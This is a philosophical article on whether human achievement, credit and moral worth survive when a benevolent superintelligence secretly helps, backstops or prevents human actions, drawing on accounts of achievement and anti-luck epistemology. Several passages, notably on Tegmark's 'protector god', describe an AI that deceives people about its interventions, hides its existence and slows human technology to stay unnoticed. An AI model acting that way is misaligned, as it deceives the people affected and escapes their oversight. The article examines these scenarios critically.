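# Whether achievement and moral growth keep their value when a superintelligence arranges outcomes

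## The question and four ways a superintelligence could arrange outcomes

The value of achievement under superintelligence is a problem in ethics about what human striving, discovery and moral learning would be worth if an artificial mind could produce the same results more easily, or had quietly ensured that people got them. The problem assumes that the machine is benevolent and succeeds at what it tries to do. Whether anyone could build such a machine is a separate question. Many of the arguments come from older philosophical debates about whether a person deserves credit for a choice that could not have gone otherwise, and why a good god would let people go wrong.

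Suppose twelve researchers have spent eleven years looking for a cure for a hereditary disease that kills most of the children born with it. They have dropped two promising compounds and lost a year to a contaminated cell line. Now they suspect a protein that everyone else has ignored. They are right, but proving it will take them four more years. A superintelligence worked out the cure long ago and could give them the formula this afternoon.

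A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. So the machine might also know better than the team whether to try a risky drug on dying children. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Those experts would put in well over a hundred thousand person-years, compared with 180 for twelve people working for fifteen years.

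Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which the machine alone performs virtually as well as the machine together with a large group of people. This is close to what redundancy means here, which is that the same result would come as well or better without human effort. They prefer their own definition, partly because it would still take people to make the machine produce results that people find worthwhile. That is some comfort to whoever chooses the goals, but less to the twelve researchers, who hoped to do the work.

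A guardian is a benevolent superintelligence with the power to secure the outcomes of human efforts. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, so a real guardian could make the team's success very likely but not guarantee it. Thought experiments tend to assume that it can, which simplifies them but makes the guardian less believable.

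The cure has instrumental value, which is the value a thing has for what it brings about, because it saves the children's lives. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. If the guardian will supply the cure anyway, the team's search loses most of its instrumental value, and it may do harm if it causes delay. Any value the search still has must then be mostly final value.

The guardian may be able to affect final value too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), Christine Korsgaard held that people value certain things, such as luxurious instruments, for their own sakes on condition that the things are useful. Medical researchers may likewise love the search for itself, but only on condition that sick children need it. If so, a guardian that makes the search useless also takes away its final value. The same entry mentions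 Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be good for its own sake because of its history. If a discovery is valuable in this way, secretly changing how it came about could change its value, even if the formula and the team's delight stay the same.

### Four arrangements

What the team stands to lose depends on what the guardian does and on how much the team knows about it.

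| Arrangement | What the guardian does | What people know | What seems most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able bystander | Could do the task better, but leaves it to people and does not step in | That it could have done the work | The point of the effort, and the wish to make it |
| Backstop | Acts only if people are about to fail or choose wrongly | Perhaps nothing, perhaps that a rescue is waiting | The stakes, and credit for choosing well |
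| Hidden help | Changes circumstances so that people's efforts succeed | Nothing about the help | Credit for the success, and a true view of one's own abilities |
| Prevention | Blocks seriously wrongful acts before anyone does them | Perhaps that such acts always fail | The moral worth of doing right, and learning from wrongs |

With an able bystander, the laboratory runs as before. The guardian keeps the formula to itself, so the children still depend on the team and the search keeps all its instrumental value. But the team is needed only because the guardian chooses to hold back, which can make the work feel like an exercise set by a teacher who already has the answers. It is also harder to call the guardian benevolent, because it needs a very good reason to let children die so that twelve people can make a discovery. The arrangement is easier to accept when little depends on the result,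 as with solving a chess problem or climbing a mountain. A milder bystander would give the formula to anyone who asked, but then the search could continue only until a sick child's parent asked for it.

A backstop lets the team try first. Suppose the guardian will release the formula if the researchers vote to close the project, but they never do. They find the cure in year fifteen, and the guardian has done nothing. If they didn't know about the guardian, those fifteen years would have gone exactly as they would have without one. Even so, the project could not have ended without a cure. It is hard to say what, if anything, an unused power takes away from people who never needed it. Philosophers call the moral version of this puzzle a Frankfurt case, in which someone acts on their own, but an intervener would have ensured the same act if necessary. Researchers who knew about the backstop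 might also work differently, skipping tedious control experiments or giving up sooner.

Under hidden help, the guardian does act. One weekend it changes an incubator's temperature by two degrees, and a neglected culture grows in a way that reveals the protein. On Monday a junior researcher notices. This takes skill, and most people would have thrown the dish out, so the discovery isn't obviously a sham. But the guardian could help more, by arranging the right conversation at a conference and a lenient reviewer for the next grant, until the team could hardly fail. The researchers would then hold a false belief about what their own abilities achieved, and they would carry it into the next project.

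Prevention applies to wrongful acts, whether or not the project would succeed. During the clinical trial, the team's statistician decides to leave two deaths out of the report so that the drug will win approval. The guardian blocks the submission. Patients are safer, and it is not obvious that anyone has lost something worth keeping. The worry is that the statistician's honest colleagues might earn less moral worth in a laboratory where fraud is impossible. Moral worth is the credit a person earns for a right act because of why they did it. The team may also never learn to check for fraud if it never experiences any.

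These arrangements overlap. A backstop becomes hidden help when it acts in secret, and prevention is much like a backstop that guards only against grave wrongs.

### Tegmark's protector god and Bostrom's solved world

Two books by writers on AI gave the question much of its present form. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) included a "protector god" among a dozen possible futures. This AI makes people as happy as it can, but only through interventions that preserve their feeling of being in control of their own destiny. It hides "well enough that many humans even doubt its existence". Some people would still suspect the truth, and they could then doubt any success, including those the AI had left alone.

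Tegmark's examples cover several of the arrangements. Had the AI existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions, which is drastic prevention. It could act as a backstop by averting an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck. It could also plant ideas for useful technologies in people's sleep, which is hidden help. The same chapter describes a cruder form of prevention from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which computers linked to people's brains switch off the muscles of anyone who seems about to commit a crime.

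Tegmark notes that a secret AI must let some avoidable suffering happen, because too many miracles would give it away. He compares it to the wartime codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who act on only a fraction of what they know. The AI may also slow human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape notice. The twelve researchers might therefore wait longer for their lucky culture under a protector god than under a guardian that did not hide. Tegmark says the AI would accept these drawbacks because the perception of freedom makes people happier overall. This explanation appeals to how people feel, which does not settle the matter if achievement has final value, because the team would feel in control whether or not the discovery was its own.

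In the future that Tegmark calls the "benevolent dictator," by contrast, the AI rules openly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary by Conn (2017) for the Future of Life Institute, says that everybody knows the AI runs society and most people approve. Poverty and disease are gone. But in Tegmark's account, there is no real point in people doing science, because the AI has already finished it, and many find their pleasant lives meaningless.

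In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what happens if the arrival of superintelligence goes well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and people reach what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains how Bostrom separates two forms of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs. People lose their salaries but can still garden, raise children and study for pleasure, and Bostrom regards the remaining problem as relatively superficial because a culture of leisure could solve it. Deep redundancy also makes the effort in activities such as gardening and studying unnecessary. Tiny machines could keep a sleeping body fit, and direct editing of the brain could put in a language without any lessons. Chace, also reviewing the book, adds parenting, since robots might be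 better at it.

The argument could extend even to parenting, which hardly anyone regards as a mere means. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* observes that much of what people call intrinsically valuable has a large instrumental part, and that it loses its appeal once their presence no longer helps. A father who learned that his daughter would do better with the superintelligence might find it hard to say what his evenings with her were for. Korsgaard's point about conditional value applies well to his case.

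On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities, which no one has yet lived without, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft body in shape. He is still optimistic. He thinks people could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do, and that ridding the world of its present ills might be reason enough to want such a future. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these gains against a loss of meaning. Chace doubts the premise, arguing that every problem people have solved so far has revealed several more. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a world with nothing left to discover, but a weaker one to the case of the twelve researchers, which requires only a machine that gets to each new problem first.

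In Bostrom's scenario, people know the machine exists and can call on it whenever they like. People under Tegmark's protector god stay busy and believe they are needed, but it deceives them about why things turn out well. A reader could reasonably think either future is worse, depending on whether they mind the uselessness in the first or the deception in the second more.

### Achievement, value and motivation

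Tegmark writes that there would be no real point in people doing science. He could mean that their results would no longer count as achievements, that the work would have no value, or that people would stop wanting to do it. Writers on the subject often treat these claims as the same, but one can be true while another is false.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds, roughly, that an achievement requires a difficult process that competently causes its product. A guardian that could help the team but doesn't changes neither the difficulty of the work nor the team's competence. Scott Alexander makes this point with Everest in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*: a climber could already hire a helicopter to the summit, and everyone regards that as cheating. The option of a helicopter doesn't lessen the achievement of those who climb on foot. Hidden help is harder to judge, because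 the guardian may have caused part of the team's success.

An activity's value is distinct from a person's skill at it and desire to continue it. Chace recounts an example that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer rewires his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs, then carves hundreds of thousands of them. Peer has skill and wants to continue, but most readers will doubt that the four-hundred-thousandth leg adds much to his life. Conversely, one of the researchers might sincerely believe that discovery is worth pursuing for its own sake, yet be unable to face another night in the laboratory when the guardian already has the answer.

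Motivation is the only one of the three that experiments can measure directly. Psychologists can test whether people work less hard when they know they will be rescued if they fail, but a drop in effort would not prove that the effort had been worthless. Enthusiasm would not prove that the effort had value either, because if the help were hidden, the researchers would not know about the incubator and would be as keen as ever.

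Anyone who wants failure to remain possible must justify that to the people it hurts, in this case the children who will die during the four years the team still needs. Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, a check for status quo bias, makes this harder because it also requires an explanation of why today's amount of failure should be the right amount.

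## What makes a success an achievement, and what makes it valuable

Whether a guardian could deprive the twelve researchers of an achievement depends on what an achievement is. Philosophers wrote little about this before Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015), and most later accounts start from hers.

Two mathematicians who prove the same theorem provide a useful test of these accounts. One is a prodigy who sees the main idea over lunch and writes out the proof that afternoon without strain. The other is slower and needs three years and many failed attempts. Both understand what they have proved, and neither had help.

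### Bradford's account

Bradford writes in *Featured Philosop-her*, a guest post that condenses the book, that every achievement has a process that leads to a product. The product may be separate from the activity, like a novel, or it may be the activity itself, like a performance of a sonata. The process has to be something an agent does, because an acorn's growth into an oak also has a process and a product, but nobody achieves anything by it.

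The process also has to be difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Bradford explains difficulty entirely by effort, so an activity is difficult for someone if it takes enough intense effort from that person. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle 2019) explains that if all effort counted, watching mindless television for long enough would be more difficult than a short but exhausting task. Bradford therefore ignores effort below a certain intensity. The remaining effort must be well above the average for that kind of activity, so a board game needs less of it than a marathon to count as difficult. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein 2016) objects that any activity belongs to many kinds, so whether it is difficult will depend on how someone chooses to classify it.

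Finally, the activity must cause the product competently. According to von Kriegstein, this means roughly that the agent has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring the product about. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot takes more of them than tying a shoe. Someone who stumbles on a cure for cancer has not achieved it. But competence doesn't require reliability. Bradford counts both the development of penicillin, which involved luck, and a win in a race against many excellent runners as achievements. Philosophers disagree about this anti-luck condition, which is meant to separate competent success from lucky success.

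Bradford argues that the value of an achievement isn't just the value of its product. Standing on top of Everest has little value in itself, so if only the product mattered, climbers who refused the helicopter would be wasting their effort. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, retells another of her arguments. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has a writer's ordinary frustrations, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones achieves more. Since the novels are equally good, she concludes that the extra value comes from the difficulty.

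Difficulty is a strange thing to value, since people mostly try to avoid it. Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation, which treats the exercise of characteristic human capacities as good in itself. Nearly all perfectionists include rationality among these capacities. Bradford adds the will, arguing that almost everyone exercises it, almost inevitably, and that it seems worth exercising. Making an effort exercises the will, and acting competently exercises reason. An achievement combines the two in a single process, and Bradford holds that this whole is worth more than its parts would be separately. Someone who hauled rocks all morning and solved easy puzzles all afternoon might use as much will and reason as someone who spent the day on a hard proof, but would miss the extra value of combining them.

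Von Kriegstein suspects that some readers will accept the will as a valuable capacity because they are thinking of the will to do right, although the will they are asked to value is closer to Nietzsche's will to power.

Bradford's explanation doesn't require anyone to need the product, which makes it promising for a world with a guardian. Dunkle reports that Bradford imagines a Utopia where everything people need comes at the touch of a button and a pill cures boredom. She thinks people there would still look for challenges, so something about difficult processes must be worth choosing for its own sake. She points out that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better. This is good evidence that people would go on wanting difficulty, but weaker evidence that difficulty has value, since Egan's chair-leg carver also wanted to continue.

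On Bradford's account, the plodder's proof has more of the value that comes from difficulty than the prodigy's does. The prodigy's proof may not be an achievement for the prodigy, because it took so little effort. Bradford accepts the same conclusion about the violinist Jascha Heifetz playing Paganini's caprices with little effort. The performance is an achievement relative to talented violinists in general but not for Heifetz, although becoming so good may have been one for him.

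### Talent, competitors and other capacities

Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, calls this picture "oddly egalitarian" because it implies that people with little talent can match anyone's achievements, as far as difficulty goes, by trying hard enough. He imagines putting as much effort into recreational football as Lionel Messi puts into professional football. Messi would still achieve more, he argues, at least partly because what Messi does is more difficult. Messi's years of training don't fully explain this, since some mediocre semi-professional has surely trained just as hard. Von Kriegstein also disagrees with Bradford about Heifetz, arguing that if the performance is an achievement at all, it has to be an achievement for Heifetz.

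He also argues that difficulty and effort don't always occur together. An Olympic dive can rank as more difficult than another without taking more physical effort. Carrying boxes down the stairs takes intense effort, yet almost anyone can do it. Von Kriegstein calls such work "hard" and reserves "difficult" for things an average adult would probably fail at. He thinks both qualities add to an achievement and suspects that the greatest achievements have both.

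An average adult would fail to prove the theorem, so on this account the prodigy gets credit for proving it. The plodder gets the same credit, plus some for the effort, and so still gets more than the prodigy.

Von Kriegstein needs to distinguish talents, which let people do more difficult things, from outside advantages such as wealth, which make the things themselves less difficult. A rich child who buys an expensive car hasn't done something difficult just because most people couldn't afford it. Advice from a superintelligence seems more like wealth than talent, though he admits that his account is only a sketch.

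Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, distinguishes effort as the total physical and mental resources that people put into a task from effort as the share of their available resources that they use. A child who swims 1,000 metres may spend no more energy than Michael Phelps would, but she comes much closer to her limit. He thinks differences in this share are the main reason why the same feat can be a greater achievement for one person than for another. He compares himself with John Nash, a mathematical prodigy. If he happened on the right idea at once and needed no more effort than Nash to find a proof, he says, his proof would be no greater an achievement than Nash's, even though he had been much less likely to find one.

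The same paper makes two further points that matter if there is a guardian. A success is more of an achievement the more the agent's actions raised its chances, so nobody achieves much by making sure that Vermont votes against the Republican candidate for president, since it very probably would anyway. Effort adds nothing to an achievement if the agent believes it doesn't affect her chances of success.

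Dunkle agrees with Bradford that difficulty consists in effort, but he measures it by other people's effort. On his view, a task is difficult if average competitors would need sufficiently more effort for it than for an average task of that kind. Competitors need not be in an actual contest. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book competes, in this sense, with people who write comparable books.

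Dunkle's account deals well with difficulties that people inflict on themselves. A scholar who injected himself with capsaicin, the burning substance in chillies, before writing an essay would have to make more effort. If he wrote as competently as usual, Bradford would have to say that he achieved more. Dunkle can say that the injection added nothing to his achievement, because his competitors don't inject themselves. Dunkle also gives full credit for effortless work. For example, Helga, an imaginary painter, follows a pleasant daily routine and one year produces a picture that starts a new movement. More controversially, he doesn't require competence, so even a treasure hunter with a dowsing rod can have a valuable achievement if the treasure was hard to find.

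By Dunkle's measure, the two proofs are equally valuable, because the theorem's difficulty for any competitor doesn't depend on who proved it. This seems unfair to the plodder. Dunkle discusses a similar complaint about the jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt, whose injury left him unable to play with two fingers. Dunkle argues that the injury didn't make Reinhardt's music a greater achievement, but that mastering the guitar again was a separate and especially difficult one. Becoming able to prove the theorem may likewise be a second achievement for the plodder.

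The value of a proof then depends on who counts as a competitor. If millions of copies of a superintelligence counted, and they proved theorems without effort, the average effort for every theorem would fall almost to zero, and both mathematicians' proofs would lose most of their value. Dunkle seems to avoid this by comparing actual persons, living or historical. Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* defends a similar limit. A fighter jet would beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, but this doesn't make being the fastest human sprinter less of an achievement, because the jet belongs to the wrong comparison class. This argument is convincing for jets and today's game-playing programs, but it would be less convincing for a superintelligence that was itself a person.

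Hirji keeps Bradford's requirements of process, product and competence but replaces difficulty with the requirement that an achievement test the limit of one or more human capacities. These capacities plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. Reaching a limit often takes effort, but sometimes ease shows that a person has reached it. A violinist who has practised a very complex piece for months may be proud precisely because he no longer struggles with it.

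So there is no single answer to which mathematician achieved more. The plodder's proof is the greater achievement of will. To judge the proofs as achievements in mathematics, we have to compare each one with what its author was capable of. If the theorem was close to the prodigy's best possible work, the idea over lunch was a great achievement, however easy it felt. If it was routine, the prodigy achieved little more than a virtuoso does by playing a beginner's tune. Hirji accepts that there is no overall ranking because she thinks people's intuitions about such cases are divided in the same way.

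Hirji's most persuasive case comes from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling, freedom and London's theatres, and he writes masterpieces. Judith gets chores and an unwanted marriage, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's account, if Judith has to struggle more than William, her achievement has greater essential value than his, and greater than it would have had if she had struggled less and written much better poems. Hirji finds this hard to believe, because the obstacles that exercised Judith's will also kept her from using her talent. Bradford can reply that William's poems still have more value overall, and that people underestimate the determination Judith needed. That reply gives Judith due credit for what she did, but it doesn't explain what she lost by being kept from using her talent.

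If Hirji is right, a helper could increase human achievement. A guardian that did Judith's chores would leave her more time for the difficulties that belong to poetry, but one that supplied her rhymes would remove some of those difficulties. The year the twelve researchers lost to a contaminated cell line was more like the chores. Saving them that year would have reduced their effort but not their opportunity to do good biology.

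### A cure and a marathon

A cure for a fatal disease and a record-breaking marathon might take equal effort and competence. Bradford would then give them the same essential value, the value every achievement has simply by being one. The cure would have more value overall, because a valuable product adds to an achievement's worth. So the children's lives add to the value of the team's work but don't make it an achievement. Bradford even counts a successful art theft as an achievement.

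Hirji gives the product a larger role because she thinks people can fully exercise some capacities only by producing something good. Judith needed to write excellent poems, and a gifted medical researcher may need to find the cure. Even so, Hirji measures an achievement by how fully the result expresses the person's ability. She says that two songwriters who each write the best songs they can are equal in creative achievement, even if one is brilliant and the other mediocre. By the same reasoning, two cures that tested their discoverers' abilities equally would be equal achievements, even if one saved three children and the other three million.

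Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, treat the value of the output as one of four variables that determine how great an achievement is. Other things being equal, they would rank the cure above the marathon. They allow achievements with neutral outputs, such as victories at the board game Go, but set aside those with harmful outputs.

An achievement also requires the agent's causal contribution to be significant and not merely lucky. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, because buying a ticket contributes too little to the win. Bill Gates was lucky too, in his background and in coming of age at the right moment, but his work contributed enough to make his wealth an achievement.

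They also consider the burden of the agent's commitment, which includes time, attention and stress as well as effort. An amateur may suffer more during a marathon than a professional, but the professional has given up many hours with family and friends to train. People can't earn extra credit by making a task arbitrarily burdensome, and a great achievement may place little burden on the agent, as when Mozart composes an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would need.

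The remaining factor is whether the person acted voluntarily. If Bill Gates had pledged his fortune to charity with a gun to his head, he would deserve less credit for it. But an act doesn't have to be voluntary to be an achievement, since an amateur who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something.

Danaher and Nyholm weigh the four variables by overall judgement rather than by a formula. The prodigy and the plodder produce equally valuable output, and their causal contribution and voluntariness are roughly equal. The plodder ranks higher on cost, unless the prodigy spent their childhood on mathematics. This account is looser than Bradford's, but it makes it easier to see how a guardian could affect one part of an achievement without changing the others.

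### What each arrangement puts at risk

The guardian's hidden help mainly affects the researchers' competence and their causal contribution. Competence depends on true beliefs about how the discovery came about, and the researchers now share the causal contribution with the guardian. Their effort and sacrifices are no less real.

If the backstop never acts, the researchers cause the whole discovery. But they make less difference to whether there is a cure, since the guardian would release one if they gave up. In this respect their work resembles campaigning in Vermont. If they know about the backstop, von Kriegstein's point about wasted effort may also apply. A researcher who only wants a cure to exist may believe that her extra effort makes no difference, in which case it adds nothing to her achievement. A colleague who wants the team itself to find the cure can still believe that effort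 matters.

Prevention can make an achievement less voluntary. A statistician who reports every death only because the guardian would block a false report is a little like the donor with a gun to his head, but one who never considers cheating acts as freely as before. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that automation makes work much less voluntary, given that the need to earn a living already limits people's freedom. A guardian that met everyone's material needs might make their striving more voluntary.

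On Bradford's account, the plodder loses nothing essential when an able bystander is present, because the plodder can still make an effort and act competently. The plodder has no reason to worry on Hirji's account either, because a person's limits don't change when something else has higher ones.

The doubt is about how much the work adds to the product's value. It hardly affects a marathon runner, whose arrival at the finish line had little value anyway, but it does affect the twelve researchers. If we treat the guardian's silence as a fixed fact about their world, their work saves every child the drug saves. If we should instead compare their work with the guardian handing over the formula, it only delays the drug. Treating the silence as fixed is harder to defend if the guardian stays silent for the team's sake.

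## Success that was guaranteed or secretly helped

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that a belief can be certain to be true without being knowledge. In his example, a man called Temp checks the temperature of his room on a broken thermometer whose reading changes at random. Whenever he looks, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match the reading, so Temp is always right.

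Temp could not easily have been wrong, so luck can't be the problem. Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit", because the helper changes the room to match them, whereas someone reading a working thermometer matches his beliefs to the room. Temp's ability has nothing to do with his being right, so he deserves no credit for it. Pritchard concludes that knowledge has two separate requirements: the belief must not be true by luck, and its truth must come from the knower's ability. The two usually go together, since people ordinarily reduce luck through skill, but a hidden helper can remove the luck without adding any skill.

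In *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, Hudson objects that Pritchard's own theory should credit Temp with knowledge, because it requires only that a true belief be the product of ability, and Temp reads the dial correctly. But Hudson also argues for an extra requirement that would let Pritchard deny that Temp has knowledge.

A guardian could treat the twelve researchers as the helper treats Temp. Suppose they settle on the wrong protein and design a useless drug, and the guardian slips the real cure into the vials before each trial. Any drug they designed would then appear to work. In the incubator case, by contrast, the protein was the key to the disease before anyone looked. The junior researcher came to believe this because the culture showed it, although the guardian chose when she would see that evidence.

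Pritchard's earlier paper *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) applied the same idea to achievement, which he thinks must be a success primarily creditable to the person's abilities. In one example, an archer called Archie shoots well, but a freak gust blows his arrow off course and another blows it back on target. Pritchard denies that this hit is an achievement, because luck came between the ability and the success. In a second version there is no wind, but Archie doesn't know that every target except the one he happened to choose has a force field that repels arrows. He could easily have failed, yet Pritchard counts this hit as an achievement because nothing interfered with the shot itself.

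Archie's hit would still be due to his skill if a guardian calmed the air before he shot, but not if it steered a bad shot onto the target. A harder case is a guardian that lets a gust push a good shot aside and then pushes the arrow back. Although this resembles a lucky second gust, a guardian that returned every shot to its original course would still let bad shots miss, so Archie's skill would determine where the arrow lands.

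### Von Kriegstein's anti-luck conditions

Saying that a success came about "because of" ability doesn't explain how to tell when it did. *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019) offers a more exact test. Von Kriegstein argues that competence depends on how the person acts on the occasion. It doesn't depend on how much they know, as Bradford's account suggests it does. Rudy believes that his car runs on AA batteries, yet he drives perfectly well, while Ben knows everything about driving but has never been in a car. Competence doesn't require a stable ability either. Ricky, a baseball pitcher with a dreadful record under pressure, throws three excellent curveballs when it matters most, and von Kriegstein counts this as an achievement.

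His first attempt, Anti-Luck 1, is that someone pursues a goal competently if, given what she does, she would reach it in most nearby possible worlds, which are roughly the ways things could easily have gone. But suppose Tony wants to save his friend Kyle's failing business and, for unrelated reasons, orders ten thousand litres of beer from a brewery without knowing that it is Kyle's. The order saves the business, but Tony hasn't achieved this. Anti-Luck 2 therefore counts only actions that the agent performs for the sake of the goal, or while aware that they make it more likely.

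Oliver, who wants to be a millionaire by the age of 24, satisfies this condition. His company is on course until a new government bans its line of business. His rich uncle then learns what Oliver does for a living, has a heart attack from outrage, and leaves him a fortune. Oliver pursued his goal competently, but his competence isn't why he reached it. Anti-Luck 3 adds that success must remain likely throughout, and Oliver's success stopped being likely when the ban took effect.

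Felix has the same goal, and his online dating site is doing well. On his 22nd birthday the army seizes power and shuts down the internet for six months. The generals then compensate every online merchant who can show he ran a successful business before the coup, and Felix's share makes him a millionaire. The generals had secretly planned the coup and the payout for years. His success was therefore likely from the beginning, and likely to happen just as it did, so he satisfies Anti-Luck 3. Felix resembles the researchers more than Oliver does, because powerful people he knew nothing about had arranged the outcome.

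One of three replies von Kriegstein considers is that Felix may have missed his real goal. People's goals are usually more specific than their descriptions of them, and if someone had described the payout to Felix in advance, he might have said that he wanted to make himself a millionaire. This reply works only for people whose goals include the process. Hidden help may defeat the goal of a researcher who wants to make the discovery herself, but a colleague who only wants the children to live still gets everything he wanted.

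Alternatively, Felix may have achieved his goal. The payout went only to merchants with successful businesses, so he would have got nothing without his hard work. Von Kriegstein thinks this view is more plausible than it first appears. The junior researcher, who kept a dish that most people would have thrown out, could make a similar argument.

The remaining reply is to add an epistemic condition, about what the agent believes and has reason to believe. If someone corrected Rudy's belief about the batteries, he would have no reason to drive differently, but if Felix had learned of the coup, he should have changed his plans. Anti-Luck 4 uses this difference. It keeps the modal clause, that the agent must reach the goal both in fact and in most nearby possible worlds, given the actions that count. It also requires her to have good reason to think her plan makes success likely. And there must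 be no unforeseen event that would have removed this reason if she had foreseen it, unless some other fact would have restored it.

Read literally, this last exception covers Felix, since knowing about the payout would have made his plan look good again. But von Kriegstein intends it for cases like one where the courts immediately strike down the ban on Oliver's business and the company carries on as planned. To exclude Felix, the exception would have to require that the restoring fact make his original route to success work again, which a payout does not do. This reading also usefully distinguishes kinds of hidden help. A guardian that repairs the laboratory's broken freezer overnight lets the team continue on its own route, while one that leaves the formula in a drawer replaces that route with another.

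Von Kriegstein says that if Felix had foreseen both events and carried on, his success would have been an achievement. This has an odd result when applied to a backstop. If the researchers knew that the guardian would release the formula when they gave up, they could vote to close the project to get the formula. The cure would then come about exactly as they planned. They would have obtained it competently, but so easily that few people would admire them for it.

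### How much difference skill makes

An account of arranged success also needs to measure how much the outcome depends on the researchers' skill. Suppose only one team is looking for a cure, and it has a hidden helper. One kind of helper arranges lucky accidents in lab dishes and lucky conversations until any team would make the discovery, even a careless one. Another kind only prevents bad luck, such as contamination and power cuts, and never supplies an idea, so a careless team does no better than it would without help.

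| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance that a cure exists: with skill / without | Chance that the team finds it: with skill / without |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0.6 / 0.05 | 0.6 / 0.05 |
| Backstop | 1 / 1 | 0.6 / 0.05 |
| Indiscriminate hidden help | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Help that only removes bad luck | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 |

Skilled work raises the chance of a cure by 55 percentage points without a guardian, and by 90 when the guardian removes only bad luck. This help strengthens the link between skill and success, so a team that succeeds has a better claim to credit than it would in an ordinary laboratory. The team may have overcome fewer obstacles, but the ones the guardian removed are like the chores that kept Hirji's Judith from her poems. When the guardian helps indiscriminately, skill makes no difference to either result.

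Suppose a research team finds a cure that a superintelligence would have supplied if they had failed. The cure would have existed without the team, but whether they found it themselves depended on their skill as much as ever. The researchers can truthfully say "we found it", but not "without us there would be no cure". The second claim may matter more to them, especially if they went into medicine to be of use.

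Anti-Luck 4's modal clause doesn't capture these differences. If the goal is that a cure should exist, the clause is most fully satisfied under the backstop and indiscriminate help, where the team's skill makes no difference to the outcome. It is only just satisfied without a guardian, since 0.6 is barely "most". If the goal is that the team should find the cure, the backstop figure falls to 0.6, as it should, but indiscriminate help still satisfies the clause fully. This is because the clause depends only on how likely success is given what the team does, not on how likely it would have been if the team had done something else. The same distinction explains how Temp's beliefs can be so secure without being to his credit.

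Von Kriegstein prefers to treat competence as a matter of degree, and he wants to give some credit to people who succeed against the odds, such as an applicant to a programme that chooses almost at random among excellent candidates. This makes the problem worse if the modal clause determines the degree, because a careless team with an indiscriminate guardian would score higher on this part of competence than a skilled team without one.

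The epistemic clause may not help either. Felix's plans depended on his not knowing about a disaster, whereas the researchers don't know about their good fortune. If they had foreseen the change to the incubator, they would have thought even better of their plan. Still, the clause requires that the agent be able to regard her actions as "making" success likely, and a team that knew it would succeed whatever it did could hardly think that. In his conclusion, von Kriegstein also says that the agent's actions must increase the likelihood of success. If this means that her actions must make a difference, they don't meet the condition when help is indiscriminate, but they easily meet it when help removes bad luck.

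But a test based only on the difference a team made would be unfair to a team with an unused backstop, since that team did all the work that produced the cure. Two races in Kelp's (2011) *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* help to explain why. In one, Ralph is by far the weakest runner, but he wins because all his rivals happen to drop out. If they hadn't, a watching demon would have stopped them, so Ralph could not easily have lost. His win is still a fluke. In the other, Ralph is the strongest runner and happens to be in lane five, while a demon is determined to stop anyone in an even-numbered lane from winning. Ralph could easily have been put in one of those lanes, but he wins by being the fastest, so his win is not a fluke.

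The explanation for a success therefore matters more than whether it could have failed. The probabilities are good evidence of that explanation, but they aren't conclusive. Even when a backstop guarantees a cure, a skilled team that never needs the backstop succeeds through skill, while a careless team that finds the cure by spilling something succeeds by a fluke.

Kelp also points out that winning a race is an achievement relative to one's competitors, while running the distance in a certain time is not. If the guardian secretly ruined a rival laboratory's samples, the team could still take pride in having found the cure, but not much in having found it first.

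### What concealment adds

People learn what they are good at partly from how their projects turn out. Suppose an observer initially thinks the team is equally likely to be skilled or careless. On the invented figures, if there is no guardian, finding a cure should raise the observer's confidence that the team is skilled from 50 to about 92 per cent (0.6 divided by 0.65). If the guardian helps indiscriminately, that confidence should stay at 50 per cent, because a careless team would have succeeded too. But since nobody knows about the help, everyone will conclude that the team is probably skilled. The junior researcher may get her own laboratory as a result, and other people's children may then depend on a talent she has never shown.

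If the guardian only removes bad luck, hiding its help mainly misleads people who fail. Successful researchers who don't know about the help will be 92 per cent confident of their skill when they should be 95 per cent. Unsuccessful ones will think there is about a 30 per cent chance that they are skilled, since skilled teams often fail in an ordinary laboratory. The correct figure is 5 per cent. They will blame bad luck that the guardian has almost eliminated, and perhaps spend another ten years on work that doesn't suit them.

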